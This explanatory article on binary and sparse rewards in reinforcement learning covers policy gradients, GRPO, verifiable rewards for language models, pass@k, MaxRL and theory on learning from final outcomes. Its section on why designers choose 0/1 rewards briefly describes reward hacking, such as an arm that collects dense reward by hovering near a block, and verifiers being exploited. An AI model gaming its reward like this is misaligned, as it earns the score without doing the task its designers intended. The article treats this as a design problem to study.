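# Binary and Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning: What They Teach, and Where They Fail

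## What binary and sparse rewards are, and how an agent learns from them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, takes actions in an environment, receives a number called a reward, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward later. It may steer a robot, play a game or write text. The designer has to decide what the reward measures and when the agent receives it. The simplest choice, and a common one, is to give 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed.

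A binary reward has only two possible values. A sparse reward is zero at almost every step of an attempt, and is often nonzero only at the end. Dense rewards give feedback at many steps, and graded rewards have many possible values, so that a better attempt scores higher. Robots and language models often learn from rewards that are both binary and sparse, so the two terms are easy to mistake for synonyms.

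### A robot arm and a block

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper. In one, the arm must grasp a block and move it to a target position.

The state is the situation at a given moment, which here means the position and speed of the gripper and the position, rotation and speed of the block. An action is four numbers. Three set the direction and distance to move the gripper, and the fourth opens or closes its fingers. The agent chooses 25 actions a second, following a rule called its policy. In the methods described below, the policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. One complete attempt is called a rollout, and in this benchmark it lasts 50 steps, or two seconds.

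At every step the reward is 0 if the block lies within 5 cm of the target and −1 if it does not. The return is the sum of the rewards over the rollout, often with a discount on later ones. Without a discount, a 50-step rollout returns −50 if the block never arrives and −30 if it spends 20 steps on the target. Adding 1 to every reward changes these returns to 0 and 20 but keeps their order, so here it makes no difference whether the rewards are 0 and −1 or 1 and 0. The choice does matter if the rollout stops at success. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, studied robots that receive −1 at every step until they reach the goal, so that the return measures how long they took. Adding 1 to each of those rewards would make every return zero, and the return would no longer distinguish fast rollouts from slow ones.

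A simpler version of the block task is enough for most of what follows. The arm receives a single reward at the end of the rollout, 1 if the block is on the target and 0 otherwise. The average return over many rollouts is the success rate, p, so an agent that maximises its expected return maximises p.

### Two values, late feedback and rare success

For an untrained arm, this reward is binary, delayed, and unlikely to be earned. Each of these properties can occur without the others. A correct guess at a coin flip might earn 1 and a wrong guess 0, but the result comes immediately and half the guesses are right on average. A final exam mark comes months after most of the studying, but it can take many values, and nearly every student scores above zero. A novice archer who measures each arrow's distance from the centre as soon as it lands gets immediate feedback on a graded scale, although a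 bull's-eye is improbable.

Research papers do not always distinguish binary rewards from sparse ones. *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017) includes a block-stacking task in which the reward counts the blocks in place. That reward is graded but "still very sparse", since it changes only when a block reaches its position. *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* (2020) introduces its sparse reward as binary, but the version for lifting a block has four values: 0 while the arm is reaching, 1 for touching the block, 1.25 for grasping it and 2.25 for lifting it.

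The designer fixes the number of values and the timing when writing the reward. The probability of success depends on the policy as well, and it changes during training. A puzzle in Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, isolates it. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target row. The rule is the same for every n, but a standard learning algorithm solved the puzzle only up to n = 13. Beyond n = 40, where the row has over a trillion settings, such an algorithm will in practice never see a reward other than −1. The same researchers at first could not train an arm to pick up a box and carry it to a target in the air. They succeeded after starting half of the training rollouts with the box already in the gripper, which left the reward as it was and made success more likely. (They later found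 that placing some targets on the table also worked.)

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, found the same pattern in text when they rewarded models for producing a particular film quotation. A model that started with a success rate of about 3.5% learned the task after a plateau of 40 training steps, while a smaller one that started at about 0.5% never did. The models differ in more than their starting rate, so this comparison alone would prove little. But the researchers also changed the starting rate directly, with extra training before the reinforcement learning. Models trained to produce the quotation then learned quickly, and models trained to avoid it failed.

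An agent that rarely succeeds at first can start slowly and still learn. In *DayDreamer* (2022), a real robot arm learned to move objects between bins from a very sparse reward. It struggled at first, began to improve after two hours, and reached 2.5 objects a minute within eight hours.

### How a policy gradient uses the reward

Many of the methods in this field are policy gradients. The agent samples a rollout, and the method works out how to change the parameters of the neural network so that the actions in that rollout become more probable. It then changes them in that direction, by an amount that depends on the reward:

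Δθ = η · (R − b) · ∇ log π(τ)

Here θ is the network's parameters, η is a small step size, R is the return, and b is a number called the baseline. Moving the parameters in the direction of the last term, ∇ log π(τ), makes the actions in the rollout τ more probable.

If the baseline b is zero, the agent learns only from its successes, because a failed rollout's update is multiplied by zero. Now suppose the arm succeeds in a quarter of its rollouts and b is 0.25. The advantage, R − b, is then 0.75 for a success and −0.25 for a failure, so failures make their actions less probable. The purpose of the baseline is to reduce the noise in individual updates. It does not change the average update as long as it does not depend on the rollout's own actions.

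The baseline has to come from somewhere. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method, trains a second network to predict the return. For language models this is expensive, as *DeepSeekMath* (2024) explains, because the second network is typically about as large as the first. It is also hard to make that network accurate at every point in a text when only the end of the text receives a reward. The paper's alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and the group supplies its own baseline. The advantage of answer i is

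A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

DeepSeek-AI used groups of 16 answers per question in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). If 4 of the 16 are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards on that question. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model, and penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself.

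### Verifiers and language models

The terms used for the robot arm also apply to text generation. Clay and colleagues describe the state as the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action as the choice of the next token (a word or a piece of one), and a rollout as a complete response. The 5 cm rule is replaced by a verifier, a program or model that determines whether an output counts as correct.

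*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the term reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training a language model on a verifier's results. Its training set held about 30,000 prompts. For mathematics, the verifier extracted the final answer and compared it with the known one. For instructions with checkable constraints, a separate function tested each type of constraint. A correct response earned a reward of 10 and any other earned 0. The size of the reward sets how much correctness counts relative to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the usual training loop, with a reward of 1 instead of 10. The loop samples a question, generates several solutions, runs the verifier, and updates the model to make the solutions that passed more likely.

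A verifiable reward can take more than two values. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) defines it as a whole number from 0 to a maximum K. DeepSeek-AI added a reward for correct formatting to the reward for a correct answer and weighted the two equally.

Such simple signals can teach a great deal. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, and the model's accuracy on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Success was not rare even at the start, when about one attempt in six was correct on average across the problems.

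The standard measure for repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k rollouts succeeds. On a single task with independent rollouts, it equals 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the probability that one rollout succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) used pass@k in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* to test OpenAI's Codex on 164 programming problems. A solution counted only if it passed all of a problem's unit tests, short checks that run the code and inspect the result. Putting an estimate of p into the formula gives a biased answer, so they drew 200 samples per problem, counted the correct ones, and computed the chance that a random k of the 200 would include at least one of them. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one sample each and 70.2% with 100.

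Pass rates vary widely around the average. On three example problems from Chen and colleagues, a single sample passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. A GRPO group of 16 samples would include at least one success about 95% of the time at a pass probability of 0.17. At 0.005, it would do so only about 8% of the time, so most groups would have no success to reinforce.

### Which action earned the reward

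The arm takes 50 actions and receives one number. If the block ends up beside the target, the cause may be a grip that closed too early, a bad final movement, or anything in between. The credit-assignment problem is working out which actions caused the result.

A plain policy gradient does not separate good steps from bad ones within a single rollout. When GRPO rewards only the final result, every token of a response gets the same advantage. A correct calculation in a wrong answer becomes less probable, along with the mistake that made the answer wrong, and a mistake in a correct answer becomes more probable. These errors cancel only over many rollouts, as steps that appear mostly in successes become more probable and steps that appear equally often in successes and failures gain nothing on average. Longer rollouts need more of this averaging. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses could be up to 32,768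 tokens long, and later 65,536, with only one correctness check per response.

An outcome reward depends only on the final result, whereas a process reward gives finer feedback by scoring intermediate steps. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution to a school mathematics problem. Every step before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, so the signal was dense but still binary. As *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) explains, such labels locate the mistake in a wrong solution, whereas the outcome reveals only that one exists. The labels add nothing for a correct solution, unless its answer was right by luck. Lightman and colleagues needed people to label the steps because they had no simple way to automate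 this, although a program could check the final answers.

### Why designers choose 0/1 rewards

One reason researchers use binary rewards is that they are easier to design. Andrychowicz and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained an arm to stack one brick on another using a cost function with five terms that had to be carefully weighted. A binary reward for the same task needs only a test of whether the brick is in place. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (2019) also uses a binary reward, based on whether the goal is reached, because good dense rewards are often hard to construct.

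A 0/1 reward also defines the goal without specifying how to reach it. In tasks where a robot hand had to turn objects, Plappert and colleagues suspected that a dense reward had favoured moving the object straight towards its goal position, when getting a proper grip first might have been better.

A binary reward also gives the agent no intermediate score to collect. The dense lifting reward in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning* gives 1 − tanh(10d) while the arm is reaching, where d is the distance between gripper and block. If d is in metres, an arm that hovers one centimetre from the block earns about 0.90 at every step without lifting anything. Earning the reward without doing what its designer intended is called reward hacking, and DeepSeek-AI gave it as a reason for not using learned reward models on reasoning tasks. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable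 yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), many RLVR systems reduce their rewards to 0 and 1 to make the verifier harder to exploit. The verifier can still reject correct answers and accept wrong ones.

Whether a 0/1 reward suits a task depends on three questions. What happens when success is so rare that the agent almost never sees a 1, as with an arm that has not yet learned to grip? What happens when success is a matter of judgement, as with an essay, and there is no equivalent of the 5 cm rule? And what does the agent fail to learn when the reward reduces a graded quantity to pass or fail, so that a block 4.9 cm from the target earns the same as one at its exact centre, and a block 5.1 cm away earns the same as one on the floor?

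## What the mathematics says about a single 0/1 signal

When success is rare, an agent learns slowly from a binary reward, and a short derivation shows how slowly. The expected value of a 0/1 reward r is the success rate p. To compute it, multiply the probability π(τ) of each possible rollout τ by its reward and add up the results. A change in the policy changes only the probabilities, and the slope of π(τ) equals π(τ) · ∇ log π(τ), so

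∇p = E[r · ∇ log π(τ)] = p · E[∇ log π(τ) | success]

where E stands for an average over rollouts. Only the successful rollouts count, so the gradient is their average direction multiplied by how often they occur.

### How the slope shrinks with the success rate

The simplest example is a policy with one parameter, θ, and two actions, one right and one wrong. It chooses the right action with probability p = sigmoid(θ) = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope of log p is then 1 − p, and multiplying by p gives

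dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

This is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.0099 at p = 0.01 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001.

If θ rises at exactly this rate, p takes about 13 units of time to reach 0.5 from 0.1, 108 from 0.01, and about 1,013 from 0.001. Nearly half of the 108 units pass before p reaches 0.02, so a plot of the success rate would look flat for a long time and then rise steeply. The plateau that Clay and colleagues saw before their model learned its film quotation has this shape, although a flat stretch can have other causes.

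The slope is zero at p = 0. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) points out that a language model that always gives the same wrong answer is therefore at a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The slope is also zero at p = 1, but there the agent has nothing left to learn.

These figures assume that the agent knows the slope exactly, but it has to estimate the slope from rollouts. When success is rare, the estimate is noisy because most rollouts change nothing and the occasional success causes a large jump. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that the signal-to-noise ratio of the single-rollout gradient, meaning its average divided by its typical (root-mean-square) size, is at most √p, which is 0.1 at p = 0.01. Averaging N independent rollouts improves the ratio by a factor of √N, so the agent needs roughly 1/p rollouts, here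 100, before the signal is as large as the noise.

The quantity p(1 − p) is also the variance of a 0/1 reward. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (2026) uses it to score how informative each prompt is and gives more rollouts to prompts with a high score.

### Groups in which every rollout gets the same reward

GRPO divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, which changes the size of the updates. In a group of 8 rollouts with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the success has an advantage of about 2.65 and each failure has one of about −0.38. A rare success therefore has a strong effect. If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every advantage is still zero.

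The chance that a group of 8 rollouts is mixed, with at least one success and at least one failure, is 1 − p^8 − (1 − p)^8, where p is the success rate. This is 99.2% at p = 0.5, 7.7% at p = 0.01 and 0.8% at p = 0.001. At p = 0.001, the model generates about 125 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, for each group it can learn from.

An average success rate can hide this problem. If every prompt in a training set has a success rate of 0.5, almost every group is mixed. If half of the prompts have a rate of 0.01 and the other half 0.99, the average is still 0.5, but only 7.7% of groups are mixed. Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, prove that for a given average success rate, differences in difficulty between prompts never increase the share of mixed groups. They also measured the effect while training the model Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics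 word problems. In one run with groups of four, 69% of the 800 logged groups had four identical rewards. The share would have been 32% if every prompt had matched the model's average success rate of about 25%.

Those groups produce no update because GRPO subtracts the group's own mean. Nie and colleagues tried a fixed baseline instead, which gives every correct answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer an advantage of −1. An update on a group of four wrong answers then makes all four less probable. The lost probability must go to other answers, some of which are correct. Averaged over many all-wrong groups, the update raises the chance that at least one rollout in a group succeeds.

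With groups of four, the fixed baseline raised accuracy from 25.5% to 73.8% on average over seven runs, while the version of GRPO used for comparison reached only 28.4%. With groups of eight, the gap shrank to about four points, at 85.8% against 81.7%. A larger group is therefore another remedy, but it requires more rollouts. Both remedies are still limited by the slope, because the useful part of the all-wrong update is proportional to ∇p. At a success rate of 0.001, almost all of the probability taken from one wrong answer is therefore likely to go to other wrong answers.

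### How many bits a verdict carries

Information theory gives another way to measure how little a rare success teaches. The entropy of a 0/1 reward,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

is the average number of bits that an observer gains from learning the verdict. It is also an upper limit on what the verdict can reveal about anything else, such as which method solves the problem. The limit is 1 bit at p = 0.5, about 0.08 bits at p = 0.01 and about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001. A success at p = 0.01 is a surprise worth 6.6 bits, but 99 verdicts in 100 are failures, and each of those is worth about 0.015.

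*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) applies the formula to groups of eight. A group with four successes carries 1 bit per rollout, and a group with one success carries about 0.54. The paper distinguishes the information in the reward from the part that training uses to update the model. For instance, GRPO uses none of the information in an all-wrong group, although eight failures show that the problem is probably hard for the model.

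In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) use the bit count to explain why reinforcement learning can succeed while changing very little of a model. They compare it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce written solutions token by token. A written solution contains many bits, but most of them concern wording and layout, and the model can't tell these from the steps that matter, so it has to learn to reproduce them all. In reinforcement learning, k rollouts on a prompt supply only k · H(p) bits of useful information, all of it in the rewards. Features that help an answer succeed correlate with reward and irrelevant features do not, so the irrelevant ones average out over many rollouts. Morris and colleagues hypothesize that a signal with fewer bits and less irrelevant detail needs fewer parameters to store.

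To test this, they froze the model and added a small correction to its weight matrices. The correction is a mix of fixed matrices, and training sets only the few parameters that determine the mix. Layers can share parameters, so the total can be as low as one. With 13 parameters (26 bytes), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 91% on GSM8K after GRPO training and 83% after supervised fine-tuning. With 120 parameters, the figures were 95% and 84%.

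It is less clear how much the 13 parameters added. The untrained model's accuracy is 76% in the paper's text but 88.2% in a results table, which takes its baselines from an earlier study, so the gain is either about 15 points or about 3. The results on harder problems are more convincing. Across six mathematics benchmarks, training 13 parameters raised the average score from 40.3% to 50.1%, and training all 7.6 billion raised it to 55.2%.

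In the GSM8K experiment, the model went through about 7,500 problems three times, with four rollouts per problem. That produced about 90,000 verdicts, each carrying at most one bit. The 13 parameters hold only 208 bits, far less than the verdicts could have supplied, so the low information content of a verdict does not by itself explain why so few parameters were enough. The frozen model must already have contained most of what it needed.

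Morris and colleagues also suggest that the knowledge may already be in the model, so that training has to change only its style, for example by making it write longer answers. Llama models needed about 500 parameters to reach 85%, many more than Qwen models, which may have seen similar problems before. The experiment by Nie and colleagues also fits this reading. Their newer and larger Qwen model solved only 25.5% of GSM8K problems before training, so much of its later gain may have come from learning to finish its answers in the expected form. Morris and colleagues tested only mathematics, where a model can have much relevant knowledge before this training starts.

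A verdict that carries few bits can still improve a model a lot, because entropy measures how uncertain the verdict was, not how useful it is. If a model uses two methods equally often and only one of them works, a single bit that identifies the working method can raise its accuracy from 50% to 100% on problems of that kind. Thousands of bits about the phrasing of a solution may not change any answers. A model that has neither method learns almost nothing from the same verdicts, because p is close to zero and nearly every verdict is a failure.

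### Giving rare successes more weight

A designer can keep the binary reward and change what training maximises. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average of log p over the training tasks instead of the average of p. Maximum likelihood training, the standard method for classifiers, maximises the log of the probability that the model gives to the right label. The paper applies the same objective to tasks in which a verifier only reports whether an answer is right.

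The slope of log p is ∇p / p, so following it weights each task by 1/p compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. In the one-parameter example, the slope becomes 1 − p, which is 0.99 at p = 0.01 instead of 0.0099. Following this slope from p = 0.01 to p = 0.5 takes about 5.6 units of time instead of 108, and starting from p = 0.001 takes about 7.9 instead of 1,013.

The logarithm also has a link to pass@k. It expands into a series,

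log p = −[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …]

and (1 − p)^k is the chance that k rollouts all fail, which is 1 minus pass@k. The slope is therefore

∇ log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

Ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. The later terms reward a policy for solving a task at least once in many attempts, and they matter most when p is small.

An agent cannot compute this slope directly, because it does not know p. The paper's method, MaxRL, samples N rollouts, takes the K that succeeded, and averages ∇ log π(τ) over those K. A plain policy gradient adds up the same terms but divides by N. When at least one rollout succeeds, the MaxRL average is an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p. When none succeeds, the method makes no update. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so the weight on a task is, on average,

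(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p

which corresponds to the first N terms of the series. Adding rollouts to a plain policy gradient only reduces its noise, but adding them to MaxRL also brings its objective closer to log p.

In practice, MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward and then divides by that mean, whereas GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Yang (2026) calculates in *ANCORA* that a single success in a group of eight gets an advantage of 7 and each failure gets −1. The weights below come from the paper's formulas. The GRPO column assumes very large groups, and the MaxRL column keeps 128 terms of the series.

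| Success rate p | Expected reward | GRPO | MaxRL, 128 terms | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 10 | 72 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 32 | 120 | 1,000 |

GRPO already gives rare successes extra weight, but it gives the same extra weight to tasks that the model almost always solves. The MaxRL weight never exceeds the number of terms, so with eight rollouts it is at most 8, even at p = 0.001, where the log objective's weight is 1,000. The difference comes from the groups without a success, which make up 99.2% of all groups at that success rate and contribute nothing, however successes are weighted. The paper lists this as a limitation.

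The main tests support the theory where successes occur. One used image classification on ImageNet, where maximum likelihood can be computed exactly for comparison. An untrained classifier picks the right class out of 1,000 about once in a thousand tries. From that starting point, the plain policy gradient made almost no progress, even with very many rollouts per image, while MaxRL with enough rollouts closely followed exact maximum likelihood.

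In a second test, a small model learned to find paths through a million different mazes. MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze beat RLOO with 128, and with 16 it beat GRPO with 128. RLOO is a plain policy gradient whose baseline is the average reward of the other rollouts. When a small language model trained on GSM8K for up to 50 passes, RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first but peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them at about 30.

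The largest test used language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 rollouts per problem. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. In seven of eight comparisons, its pass@k was higher than both the GRPO model's and the untrained model's. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than the GRPO model to do equally well.

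These results come from the method's own developers, and preliminary independent evidence is less favourable. Yang used the same mean-based normalisation for program verification and saw no large or consistent advantage over the GRPO version in early runs, though these were not a controlled comparison. Giving rare successes a large weight may also cause harm when the verifier makes mistakes. If a model cannot solve a problem and the verifier wrongly accepts one answer in a thousand, every "success" is an error, and the log objective gives these errors the greatest weight. MaxRL is designed for binary rewards, and *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops a counterpart for graded ones.

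### Equal scores for varied and repeated answers

Even when success is common, a binary reward can fail to distinguish between very different policies. Suppose a question has three correct answers. A policy that always gives the first one has a success rate of 1. So does a policy that gives all three equally often, and so does every mixture of the two. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this a degeneracy, meaning that infinitely many policies reach the maximum expected reward. Maximizing the logarithm of the success rate instead does not help, because it is also the same for all of them.

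A graded reward with a single best answer would not have this problem, although it would favour repeating that answer. Whether the degeneracy matters depends on the use. If the model always reaches a correct answer in the same way, a user who wants one correct number loses nothing, but someone who wants several different proofs, or who samples many answers to a harder problem hoping that one will work, may lose a lot.

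The usual remedy is the penalty for drifting from the starting model, or base model, which GRPO includes. The training then maximises

success rate − β · KL(q ‖ a)

where q is the policy, a is the base model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL(q ‖ a), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(q(y)/a(y)) over the outputs y that the policy produces. It is zero if the two are identical, and it grows as the policy concentrates on outputs that the base model rarely gives.

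Of the policies that are always correct, exactly one has the smallest penalty, and Dymetman calls it the filtered model. It is the base model with the wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the correct ones all scaled up by the same factor. As β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the filtered model, so in principle even a very weak penalty is enough to resolve the degeneracy.

Dymetman's five-output example shows how this can go wrong. The base model gives five outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are correct. He compares four policies, and the last two columns here give each policy's score under a stronger and a weaker penalty.

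| Policy | Probabilities of the five outputs | Success rate | KL from base model | Score at β = 0.1 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| One answer only | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |
| Varied, more errors | 0.186, 0.409, 0.335, 0.028, 0.042 | 0.93 | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Mostly one answer | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |

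The filtered model has the highest score in both columns. But a neural network may not be able to represent it, since that would require removing every wrong answer while keeping the proportions of all the correct ones. Of the other three, the varied policy scores highest at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.01 it scores lowest and the policy that repeats a single answer scores highest. With a weak penalty, a small gain in success rate outweighs a large loss of variety. A single answer is also easy for a network to learn, since the network only has to make one token probable at each step.

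Dymetman then trained a policy small enough for exact calculation. It writes sequences of three symbols from an alphabet of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot check the last symbol against the first or represent the filtered model. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% of its probability to the three sequences that repeat one symbol throughout, although the other six correct sequences had about 49% of the probability in the filtered model. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to just one of those three sequences.

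He presents this as a failure of the objective, because policies of the same limited kind can come much closer to the filtered model. One of his two reference policies does, but it is correct only about 39% of the time, compared with 35% for the base model and nearly 100% for the collapsed policy. For this small policy, variety and correctness conflict, and which matters more depends on the purpose. The conflict might be much milder for a larger network, but the example cannot show by how much.

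Dymetman argues that training could target the filtered model directly by reversing the divergence, which would penalize the policy for giving too little probability to any correct answer. This requires samples from the filtered model or a good approximation of it, which take a lot of compute to produce when correct answers are rare.

### What the derivations leave out

Most of these calculations treat each task as if it had its own success rate and its own parameters. A neural network uses the same parameters for all its tasks, so an update from one problem changes the success rate on others. A problem with p = 0.001 may yield no mixed groups for a long time and still become solvable because the model learned something useful from easier problems. The study by Morris and colleagues is strong evidence of this sharing, because 13 numbers cannot store separate lessons for 7,500 problems. Sharing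 can also do harm if reinforcing a habit that works on easy problems makes a rarer method less likely on hard ones.

Dymetman's account of lost variety is meant to explain why pass@k sometimes falls during training, a drop that researchers have measured in language models. But a policy that always gives the same correct answer to a question has a pass@k of 1 on that question. Pass@k can fall only on questions where the policy's usual approach fails, so the explanation depends on how narrowing the policy on one question affects its answers to others. The derivation does not determine that effect.

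This analysis also leaves out the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. Common optimizers such as Adam and AdamW divide each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so a slope of 0.0099 need not produce a step 25 times smaller than a slope of 0.25. They also use momentum, which carries part of each update into later steps. Yang points out that a rare mixed group can therefore keep moving the model through later groups that provide no signal. If the update from the mixed group pointed in a poor direction, the later movement does too.

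The path an optimizer takes can also determine which solution it reaches. When Dymetman gave his three-symbol policy full access to the earlier symbols, it could represent the filtered model exactly, and that model's score was nearly the best possible under a weak penalty. The policy still collapsed onto very few answers when trained from the base model, because moving towards those answers raised the success rate steeply early in training. It collapsed much less when training started from the solution for a stronger penalty.

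## When learning from final outcomes is provably possible, and when it is not

A combination lock is the worst case for a reward that comes only at the end. The agent enters H digits, each with A possible values, and receives a reward of 1 for one sequence and 0 for every other. With 20 binary digits, there are 2^20 sequences, or about one million. An agent that guesses at random needs about a million attempts on average. One that never repeats a guess needs about half a million, and no algorithm can do better, because a failure rules out only the sequence just tried.

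Agents do learn some long tasks from a single final reward, so those tasks must have structure that the lock lacks. Several theorems identify such structures, and each relies on an assumption that the lock violates.

### Rewards that add up over the steps

Suppose the lock showed how many digits were right. The agent could enter any sequence, then change one digit at a time and see whether the total rises or falls. After 20 attempts it would know every digit, and it could open the lock on the 21st. The feedback still comes only at the end of each attempt, but it is now a sum of 20 parts, which the agent can work out by comparing totals.

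Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) prove a general version of this in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*. They assume finitely many states and actions, with a separate average reward for each state–action pair. The agent sees which pairs it visited and the total reward, so each rollout gives one noisy linear equation in the unknown average rewards, which the agent estimates by least squares. They measure performance by regret, the total reward lost so far compared with the best policy. Their bounds on regret grow with the square root of the number of rollouts, so four times as many rollouts halve the bound on the average loss per rollout.

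The original lock breaks the additivity assumption, because no set of per-digit rewards adds up to 1 for one sequence and 0 for all others. The lock would satisfy it if the state showed whether every digit so far was right, for instance with a pin that stays raised until the first mistake. The whole reward then comes from entering the correct last digit while the pin is up. An agent that watches the pin needs at most 21 attempts, since each failure reveals the first wrong digit.

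A plain policy gradient would gain nothing from the pin at first, because it learns from rewards and an untrained policy still succeeds about once in a million rollouts. Efroni and colleagues note that policy gradients can need exponentially many rollouts when exploration is hard. Their guarantees apply to algorithms that explore deliberately.

A yes-or-no label for the whole rollout gives the agent less information than a total does, but Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* that it can still be enough to learn from. They describe each rollout by a list of known numbers, called features, and assume that the log-odds of success are a weighted sum of them. The agent estimates the weights by logistic regression, then picks the policy that would do best if the remaining uncertainty were resolved in its favour.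 Its regret also grows with the square root of the number of rollouts.

This model excludes the lock because it makes the odds of success change gradually. Suppose the features record the digits, the right code succeeds 95% of the time, and any single wrong digit reduces this to 5%. Each wrong digit must then lower the log-odds by about 5.9, so a sequence with every digit wrong has log-odds of about −115. The regret bound contains a factor √κ, where κ is the largest value of 1/(p(1 − p)), and here √κ would be at least about e^57. The slope in the earlier one-parameter example is also p(1 − p), and in both cases learning is slow where p(1 − p) is small.

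In *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025) extend the approach to scores with several levels. They prove the same square-root growth for an agent that already knows how its actions change the state.

### Coverability

The bounds for totals and for binary labels get worse as the number of states grows, so they offer little for images or text. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, use a different measure of difficulty, called coverability. Imagine choosing, for each step of the task, one fixed mixture of states and actions to practise on. If the mixture is good, no policy visits any state–action pair much more often than the mixture contains it. The coverability coefficient C is the smallest achievable limit on that ratio:

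C = min over mixtures μ of the max over steps h, policies π and pairs (s, a) of d(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at step h, and μ(s, a) is that pair's share of the mixture for that step. If C is small, one modest collection of experience is relevant to every policy the agent might consider.

The lock's coverability depends on what the state records. If the state is the list of digits entered so far, the last step has A^H state–action pairs, and for each pair some policy reaches it with certainty. The mixture must therefore give each pair a share of at least 1/C, and since the shares sum to 1, C is at least A^H. If the state records only the position and whether the pin is up, the last step has 2A pairs, so C is at most 2A with an even mixture, or 4 for binary digits.

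Chen and colleagues prove that when the total reward lies between 0 and 1, an agent can get within ε of the best policy using a number of rollouts proportional to C · d · H³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. C is the coverability coefficient, H is the number of steps in the task, and d measures the complexity of the functions the agent uses to predict rewards and returns. A comparable guarantee for an agent that sees the reward at every step requires fewer rollouts by a factor of only about H. So if coverability is bounded, moving the feedback to the end of a 20-step task multiplies the number of rollouts in the guarantee by about 20.

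To separate the contributions of different steps, the algorithm follows its current policy for the first h steps and a fixed reference policy for the rest, repeating this for every h. It estimates rewards and returns together and acts on the most optimistic estimates that fit the data. The more obvious approach of fitting a reward model first and then exploring with it can fail because the agent may never collect the data that would correct the model.

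The theorem assumes that the agent's functions can represent the true rewards and returns, and the algorithm has to solve an optimisation problem that generally takes a lot of computation. The paper gives a simpler algorithm for deterministic environments, which include text generation. But the state in text generation, like the list of digits, records everything written so far, so C can be enormous unless the policies under consideration are few or similar.

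### When the final reward hides the steps

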